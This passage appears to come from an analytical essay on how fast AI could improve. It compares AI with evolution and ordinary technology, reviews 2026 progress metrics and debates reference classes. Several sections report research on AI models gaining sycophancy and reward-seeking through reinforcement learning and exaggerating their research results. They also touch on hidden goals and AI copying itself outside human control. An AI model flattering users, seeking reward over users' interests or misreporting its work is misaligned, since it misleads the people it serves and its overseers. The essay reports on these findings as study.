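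Developers have found partial ways around the problem, though none of them changes a model's parameters while it is working. Chatbots can save notes about a user and read them in later conversations, and an AI agent can leave files for the next agent. A model can also write many training examples for another model, which Kulveit describes as a roundabout way to pass on knowledge, since the second model has to rebuild it from human language.

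Continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its parameters from experience, would be much closer to how people learn. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that released models could accumulate knowledge only in training or in the limited text they can read at once. Notes and files have made that text more useful, but in late 2026 reinforcement learning researchers, including Apollo Research in its work on how traits spread, still treated learning as happening mainly during training. If developers made continual learning reliable, each useful discovery could reach every copy of a model, whereas human brains can't share what they learn this way. Progress could then speed up considerably, though the calculation above gives no reason to expect a leap on the scale of the human one from this change alone.

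### Systems that developers grow

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that developers grow AI systems instead of building them. Engineers know how gradient descent adjusts the parameters, but they can't tell from the trained parameters why a model gave a particular answer. An aircraft engineer can usually trace a fault to a part that someone designed, while an AI developer often has to train the model further and see whether the unwanted behaviour goes away.

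In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo considers what this implies for takeoff speed. He points out that optimisers such as gradient descent do most of the detailed design of a network, while people contribute at a high level. Researchers don't understand the details, so their intuitions are a poor guide to what makes a network work, and they are more likely to miss an important idea. People have the human brain as an example to copy, but they have learned little from it about how intelligence works.

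He also thinks developers may know which ability they want and still fail to specify it. They may not be able to give good enough feedback, set up the right tasks, or get several AIs to interact in the right way. This weakens Christiano's case for smooth progress, which assumes developers select for usefulness.

But opacity does not by itself make progress sudden. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 show that developers can forecast some measures of performance without understanding the network, though they can be much less certain which skills will come with an improvement in those measures.

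More computing power could either smooth out progress or make it more uneven. Ngo reasons that if computing power can replace human insight, its steady growth will keep progress going between good ideas. If insights mainly help researchers make better use of computing power, a good idea will cause a larger jump when more of it is available. He suspects that AI has moved from the first situation towards the second, as researchers have given up on programming in specialist knowledge, but says he is very uncertain.

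### Evolutionary methods inside AI development

Some AI developers use evolution directly. In a method called evolution strategies, a program makes many copies of a network and adds a little random noise to the parameters of each. It scores the copies on a task and then moves the original network towards those that did best:

new parameters = old parameters + (step size) × average of (score × noise)

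Evolution strategies train a neural network by testing many randomly altered copies and averaging the alterations, giving more weight to those that score better. This is a form of variation and selection, but the average points roughly in the direction of steepest improvement, so with enough copies the network follows nearly the same path as it would under gradient descent. Researchers have used the method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters that had already been trained on text with gradient descent, a much larger job. A developer's switch from one method to the other would not by itself be a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

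AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies selection to computer programs. A language model generates changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. It also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself uses, by about 1%. This shows that a model can help speed up its own training, though a 1% gain is too small to set off rapid self-improvement.

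AlphaEvolve's variations are also very different from random mutations. Its language model was trained on a great deal of human code, so it proposes changes that have some chance of working. This removes one of the main reasons natural selection is slow. But as Byrnes's argument implies, the method is most useful where tests are quick and take little compute. If scoring a new design means training a large model for months, the method can't go through many generations, even if the proposed changes are very good.

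### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the closest mathematical connection to evolution. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat every possible answer to a question as a member of a population. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let w be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

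change in T = Cov(w, s) + average of (w × change in s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait changes between generations. The last term is zero for traits such as flattery, where a given answer always shows the same amount of the trait.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If one training step makes agreeing answers 10% more likely and other answers 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and agreement rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the grader rewards only correct answers, as long as agreeing answers are correct more often than others.

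Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", and the model received a reward only for the right answer. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion on separate test questions. A random guess is right only a quarter of the time, so following suggestions that were right half the time earned more reward during training than guessing.

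The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it follows from the definitions and holds for any process that changes the proportions in a population, including dog breeding. The researchers also had to look at the model after each training step to calculate w, so the equation accounted for each change without predicting it. The equation is useful for tracing where a trait came from, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning will produce sudden leaps just because human evolution did.

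Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, goes further towards explaining why traits spread. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as trying to please the grader. A strategy that helps in only one task gets little reward when that task is a small part of training.

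An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, thinking about the reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied training must be.

In real systems, reinforcement learning can select for reward-seeking, but it doesn't do so in every model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that did not include safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or some other authority wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect.

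Natural selection can't favour a variant that doesn't exist, and reinforcement learning has a similar limitation with actions a model has never tried. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on a game in which a key usually works and a hammer is sometimes better. If the earlier training examples had shown a switch to the hammer in one out of 23 decisions, nine out of ten runs learned to switch when the hammer was better. If the switch was much rarer, reinforcement learning made the models stick with the key and perform worse than before.

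But in one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, and its chance of using the hammer under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Practice under other rules had changed parameters that the model also used for this one. Genes can have several effects too, but selection can't spread an improvement to untried situations as quickly. A skill could therefore appear across many tasks at once after developers trained the model on only a few.

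### What the comparison implies for speed and goals

Different parts of AI development resemble different processes. Training on text is most like learning in one lifetime, except that the learner starts with random parameters and has no childhood drives. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding, because a grader selects among behaviours that already occur. AI research is mostly engineering, with some trial and error. Systems that pass notes, code and discoveries to one another are beginning to have something like culture.

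Research and the sharing of knowledge matter most to the speed of AI takeoff. Gradient descent has been used to train AI for years without producing a leap like the one humans made, so its resemblance to evolution is only a weak reason to expect one now. AI progress could accelerate greatly if AI systems did the research themselves or kept far more of what they learn. The rise of humans shows that accumulating knowledge can eventually be very powerful, but its timing is a poor guide to AI because AI doesn't have to start from nothing.

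The training process matters more for an AI system's goals, and the comparison with selection is harder to dismiss there. Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI systems to domesticated animals, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. They reject the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI systems selfish, because although blind natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, breeders have produced gentle dogs. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and they think AIs that copied themselves without human control would be very dangerous.

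A breeder's control also has limits. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, noted that people can select only for what they can see. A grader likewise can't distinguish between models that give the same answers for different reasons. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the copies of an AI as a lineage whose members all face the same conditions, so people may keep or discard all of them together. This gives developers a powerful way to remove a model that behaves badly, but no way to select against a goal that hasn't affected its behaviour.

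Pope also rejects the usual evolutionary argument about goals. In that argument, evolution trained humans to spread their genes, and they stopped doing so once they moved from the savannah to cities. He replies that each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs rather than one trained system in two places. His reply is effective against the evolution mapping, but Byrnes's story leads to a similar worry without that mapping, because Ev's humans learn throughout their lives and still surprise her.

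A forecaster can therefore accept the comparison with evolution as a warning about the goals AI systems may end up with, but reject it as a forecast of how fast they will improve. Engineers making steady, predictable progress could still produce a system whose goals they had not chosen. A forecaster could also accept the comparison for speed and reject it for goals.

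## Measurements of AI progress to date

AI's own record tests the two comparisons more directly than the history of apes or ships does. If AI develops like an ordinary technology, the measures developers work hardest to improve should rise smoothly, and sudden gains should come mostly in abilities nobody was trying to improve. Rivals should also stay close to the leader. If AI develops as human ancestors did, even the measures developers care about should jump once a system crosses some threshold. In Yudkowsky's version, the leader should then pull away.

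Both accounts allow smooth progress before the threshold, so a smooth record does little to distinguish them. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a record had a 95% chance of appearing by now if AI is like ordinary technology and an 80% chance if it is like human evolution. Seeing a smooth record should multiply the odds in favor of ordinary technology by 95/80, or about 1.2. A clear jump would instead multiply the odds in favor of evolution by 20/5, or 4.

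### Predictable errors and surprising skills

The best case of predictable progress is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers trained a series of much smaller models and fitted a curve to their prediction errors:

error = a × Cᵇ + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. If b were −0.05, ten times the computing power would remove about 11% of the avoidable error. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error, and the researchers also predicted how often it would solve a set of programming problems. But they could not predict every result. On one test of reasoning about past bets, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

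*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists many examples. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero at sizes below about 13 billion parameters, and scores rose sharply from there.

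Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a whole ten-digit answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct answers, its progress in arithmetic looked smooth. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

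This explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models did no better than guessing on some tests until their training error fell below a certain point, even with a measure that gave partial credit.

It also matters for takeoff that people often need a completely correct answer. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, and a phone number that is 95% right won't reach the intended person. Smooth improvement in the underlying accuracy helps only a forecaster who knew to track it, as shipowners could have tracked the range of aeroplanes.

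### Task length and combined scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve to each model's results, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the human's time, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With k at 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete a four-hour task one time in five.

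The time horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its original data, which run from 2019 to 2025. In the newer trend, from 2023 onwards, the horizon doubles every 129 days, which raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about sevenfold. Although progress has sped up, no single model is years ahead of the rest.

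This measure is failing just as its results become most interesting. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. If the recent trend has continued, the horizon is now about 60 hours, but METR's tasks could not distinguish that from a much larger jump.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this trouble by combining more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It estimates how hard each test is using results from models that took several of them. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That roughly coincides with the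 rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

AI Impacts' method for measuring jumps can be applied to this index. GPT-5 came out 15 months, or 1.25 years, before Fable 5.2, so at 15 points a year the newer model was

(174 − 150) / 15 − 1.25 ≈ 0.35 years

or about four months ahead of trend. This is nowhere near the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. But a ten-year jump would now take 150 points at once, almost three times the whole rise since GPT-4. AI could pass human ability by a wide margin without ever producing a jump that large, so its absence is less reassuring than it sounds.

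Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a similar index. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, scoring nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Nine points is a large gain on this index, where the current leader scores 65 and the median of comparable models is 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. However, the gain is measured against Google's own earlier model, and part of it was catching up with other companies. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis reported a small further gain for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

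Nobody can say how many years of progress Carbon's nine points represent, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing its index. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when the company introduced version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

### A sudden rise in paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring usefulness, which Christiano expects to rise smoothly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

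This is the most sudden rise among the broad measures, but as with emergent abilities, all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a client accepts a ten-part project only if every part is good enough. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time succeeds with 2.5% of projects. At 86% it succeeds with about 21%, and at 92% with about 41%. So a moderate improvement in each part could have produced the whole rise.

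This explanation gives gradualists little support, because clients pay for finished projects. But the index is little more than a year old, so there is no earlier trend to compare a jump against, and it covers only freelance projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

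### Whether advances leak between developers

Hanson's case against a single winner depends on innovations spreading between AI projects, whereas the species barrier kept human genes from spreading to chimpanzees. The public record mostly supports him. Globaia counts 12 changes since March 2023 in which company leads Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 held first place longer than any other model, so leads have, if anything, become shorter. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its index, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 50, 49 and 48.

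Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are also close behind, and the best of them are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three months on average. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* lists early 2026 scores of 57 for the leader, 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about two months older, and 50 for GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model.

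Sources disagree about how the Chinese developers keep up. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

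How widely Hanson's argument applies depends on why rivals keep up. If they keep up because researchers everywhere read the same papers and have the same ideas, a leader can do little to stop them. If they depend on distillation, a leader can stop them by keeping its best model to itself. A company would probably do that anyway if the model were most valuable for its own research.

Leading companies seem to have secrets worth keeping. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic also has internal models better than its public ones, so public rankings may understate the real gaps.

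As with trade secrets, a fixed delay leaves a rival further behind in capability when the leader moves faster. A three-month delay amounts to about four points on Epoch AI's index if the leader gains 15 points a year, and more than seven if it gains 30.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important step in Yudkowsky's argument is an AI improving the process that improves AI. Companies have only recently begun to publish measurements of this.

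OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks finished this way rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so some of the rise may not come from better agents.

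The number of tasks finished can grow faster than research progresses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company's overall pace would probably lag behind such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks. Measures of code output have the same weakness. Anthropic's staff now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this makes each of them more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and AI didn't help with that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of research they did.

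Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal measure of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements can be true if the help began to matter after October, or if DeepMind needed it just to keep up its old pace as improvements became harder to find. The October report is stronger evidence than the interview because it includes measurements.

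METR's study of Anthropic has the strongest evidence of a speed-up. It compares progress since October 2025 with the period before, mostly using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
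| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, with 1.3 or 3 times no surprise |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic was behind in 2025 and then caught up, or because other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index also includes more programming tasks than Epoch AI's, which may matter because programming is the skill most likely to speed up AI research.

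A doubled pace would require a much larger change in how fast people work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Call their usual contributions a and c. If c stays the same, better algorithms must arrive m times as fast to double the total:

m × a + c = 2 × (a + c), so m = 2 + c / a

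To double the overall pace of AI progress while computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if computing power normally contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 times as fast if it contributes equally. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times the labour because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

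The agreement is striking, but it depends on her assumption that extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. People are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them, so their twelvefold estimate is weak evidence.

A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend, which is an acceleration rather than a discontinuity. It also fits the gradualist view, because AI began to speed up research well before it could do the research alone. Globaia reports that Claude led 1% of the kinds of work involved in building Anthropic's models in March 2026 and 26% by August, but fully automated none of them, and a person still approved the results.

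*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports an experiment that found a similar limit. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. AI seems to be far better at carrying out research than at coming up with ideas worth pursuing.

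The data do not yet show whether the speed-up will reinforce itself. Anthropic may have moved once to a faster pace, or each improvement may be helping to produce the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at the release of Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Other commentators think a single step still fits. In the AI Futures Project's model, a steady doubled pace would produce about two years' worth of progress in 2027, while a self-reinforcing speed-up would produce four or five.

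Even people who expected AI to speed up research were surprised by how soon it happened. Three months before METR's report, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project put the chance of such a fast pace below 4%.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI's results have changed most abruptly in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), judged that nobody would have been likely to find the counterexample by brute force.

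In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The number of famous problems solved by AI went from roughly none to several in about six months, while the combined indices rose modestly. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a smooth rise in ability can have abrupt results. It is weaker evidence for a jump in ability itself, because the count stays at zero until a system is good enough to solve one of these problems.

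The proofs also bear on Byrnes's three ingredients of progress: generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. AI can generate new mathematics. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a formal proof, can do much of the selecting. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for such a checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a checkable form in 30 hours. Selection still fails sometimes. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

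There is some evidence, though less, of AI building on earlier results. In October OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large matrices, or grids of numbers, and outside researchers then proved the result themselves. In November an AI-generated paper added a proof that no method can do fundamentally better. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, whereas many researchers had expected the limit to be n². This sequence of discoveries is short, and people helped connect one to the next.

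The October problems also came from people. Mathematics is open-ended partly because mathematicians invent new questions and concepts, and solving a list of old problems does not test whether a model can do this. Most models also do not keep what they learn from their own attempts. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that models struggled to improve at a complicated board game by playing it.

AI systems can read one another's published proofs, and mathematics may be the first field in which they build up knowledge with little human help. This will be harder in AI research, because testing an idea there takes far longer than checking a proof.

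## Disputes over reference classes and whether they can be settled

AI's record so far is compatible with the histories of both biological evolution and ordinary technology, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for takeoff still has to choose between them. In October 2005, three years before their debate on takeoff, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether anyone can make this kind of choice fairly.

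On the Extropy-chat mailing list, Yudkowsky said that no past event was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without such close similarity. He proposed collecting predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, then counting how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find before he chose that class. He asked why Hanson didn't use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Yudkowsky held that an outside view exists only when a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

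### The charge of reference class tennis

Yudkowsky was using the phrase "reference class tennis" by late 2009, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009). He suspected that people start from an intuition and then look for similar cases to justify it. His own rule was to stop comparing and study the causes at work in the case itself. Taw thought that even a fairly bad reference class was far more reliable than the best inside view anyone could expect, but gave no data.

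Another commenter imagined meeting a bear. Most land mammals are harmless, but most carnivorous predators are dangerous, so whether to run seems to depend on which class is used for the bear. taw pointed out that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, which makes that class even safer than land mammals.

Yudkowsky made the complaint at length in June 2012, while arguing with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had compared advanced AI with Google Maps. He said that the possible analogies are unlimited and that everyone has a different favourite. The computer scientist Perry Metzger expected AI to bring a ruthless evolutionary struggle. Hanson expected something like the farming and industrial revolutions, with many AIs competing until most earned barely enough to live on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors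 on a chip, and expected similar trends to keep benefiting humanity. Yudkowsky said he could have a real conversation with Bostrom, because they discussed how particular plans would work and didn't insist that AI must resemble something else.

Yudkowsky later said he used the phrase for disputes in which many classes are available, each player has a favourite, AI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, and whoever cites the class treats it as the end of the argument. One reader objected that this definition makes anyone who plays the game wrong from the start, and joked that Yudkowsky had a favourite class too, that of things best understood by studying the details and ignoring how similar cases turned out.

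### Hanson's demand for tested concepts

Hanson replied in early 2013 with "Foom Debate, Again" on Overcoming Bias. He denied that he had one true analogy. He took only a weak prior, a starting estimate that other evidence can change, from the three great speed-ups in growth, and he didn't claim that the next speed-up must have the same causes.

Hanson's main point was that anyone who compares AI with the past has to decide which similarities matter, and should do so using categories that a large research community has already found useful. For a broad growth in abilities, he thought the best source of categories was the economics of growth, which has many models and studies of what speeds growth up or slows it down. Yudkowsky counted only the origin of life and the arrival of humans as changes to the basic structure of optimization. Hanson answered that almost any process of biological or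 economic growth can count as optimization, so Yudkowsky was relying on his own judgement about which changes were "basic".

Hanson wanted established concepts to shape how people think about AI only until AIs substantially improved themselves. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, which may be an early case of such self-improvement. If so, AI's own record should now count for more than it did in 2013, even by Hanson's standard.

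In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky explained why he distrusts concepts taken from past trends. He borrowed the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a trend can break when the behaviour that produced it changes. Economists had observed a regular trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect it, and the trade-off no longer held.

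Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those computers, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling. The next would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

At that point, the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky didn't believe the figure, but he thought faster researchers would outpace the old trend. He admitted that such models are hard to fit to limited data, because nobody can directly measure quantities like the difficulty of designing the next chip.

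Hanson's preference for tested concepts is sensible as long as the future resembles the cases they were tested on. Growth economists tested their concepts on economies in which people did all the research, and with a self-improving AI, people no longer would. But a theorist can stretch an untested concept to fit almost any history.

### Yudkowsky's own use of evolution

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) said that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, he would group it with the great changes in how optimization works, alongside the origin of life and the arrival of human design. He would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. But he declined to rely on the comparison, since self-improving AI is neither of those events.

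The charge of reference class tennis fits Yudkowsky's class well. He picked its two members, the origin of life and human thought, because each was a dramatic break, so the class was bound to predict another one. AI may resemble the origin of life at least as much as human thought does, but only because the class is so loose. Two events this different give a forecaster almost no statistical basis for a prediction.

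Yudkowsky's use of evolution in 2013 is easier to defend. He listed about a dozen growth histories, including those of chess programs, computer chips, scientific papers and hominid brains. Only some were exponential. He argued that they are all facts about what different kinds of investment produced, and that a good causal model should fit every one of them, so nobody should treat them as rival candidates for AI's growth curve.

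On this approach, human evolution can be evidence against a model even if it doesn't supply a base rate. For example, the fossil dates discussed earlier count against a model in which each gain in intelligence takes ten times as much evolution as the last. But this result applies to AI only if the difficulty of improving brains through mutation indicates how hard it is to improve programs through research. Fossils can't show that, so Yudkowsky still has to judge which similarities matter.

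He thinks causal disagreements are at least easier to work on. Two people with different models can look for evidence about each proposed cause, whereas two people with different reference classes have nothing left to discuss. This is true in principle, but he and Hanson argued about causes for weeks in 2008 without agreeing.

The outcome might not settle the dispute either. Yudkowsky predicted that people would say AI had resembled the origin of life if takeoff was sudden, or farming if the world economy accelerated. If nothing much happened, they would compare AI with failed prophecies about the end of the world.

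### One event in many classes

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem, and it long predates the debate about AI. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is considering a move to Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Smith belongs to both groups, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should move.

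More data about the two groups wouldn't necessarily help. If 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives moved to Madeira, the island might harm 900 of the English and help 900 of the consumptives. If 50 people belonged to both groups, it could harm all 50 or help all 50 without changing the figures for either group.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith this would be English consumptives, provided enough of them had gone to Madeira. For disputes about the future, a commenter on taw's post similarly proposed taking the overlap between the classes each side prefers. With AI takeoff, however, the overlap is empty. Human evolution produced a new kind of mind, and engineers have produced many technologies for profit, but no past event combined the two.

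Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every useful account of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Other accounts define it as the support that evidence gives to a claim, a physical tendency, or a person's degree of belief. Hájek argues that each account either needs some way of choosing how to classify an event or is too uninformative to guide decisions. For example, someone who reports a 30% degree of belief in a sudden takeoff still has to explain why the evidence makes 30% more reasonable than 3%.

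Hájek solves part of the problem by treating every probability as conditional. The chance of a jump if AI resembles human evolution and the chance if it resembles ordinary technology are then two different quantities, and both can be correct. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that choosing a different definition of probability won't help, because the task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain people's beliefs.

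*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem when someone predicts many cases at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A car insurer, for instance, can group thousands of drivers by age, town or type of car and keep whichever grouping best predicts their claims. Forecasters cannot test the evolution and technology classes this way because they do not have thousands of AI takeoffs to compare.

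### What the evidence for outside views covers

The term "outside view" comes from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. They described it as relying on the statistics of "a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". Under this definition, the forecaster still has to decide which respects are relevant, which is the difficulty in choosing a reference class.

The experiments that support outside views mostly avoid disputes over reference classes by using very similar cases. In one that Yudkowsky describes, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when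 they said they usually finished such work. Last year's shopping is a good guide to this year's because the same person does much the same thing for the same reasons.

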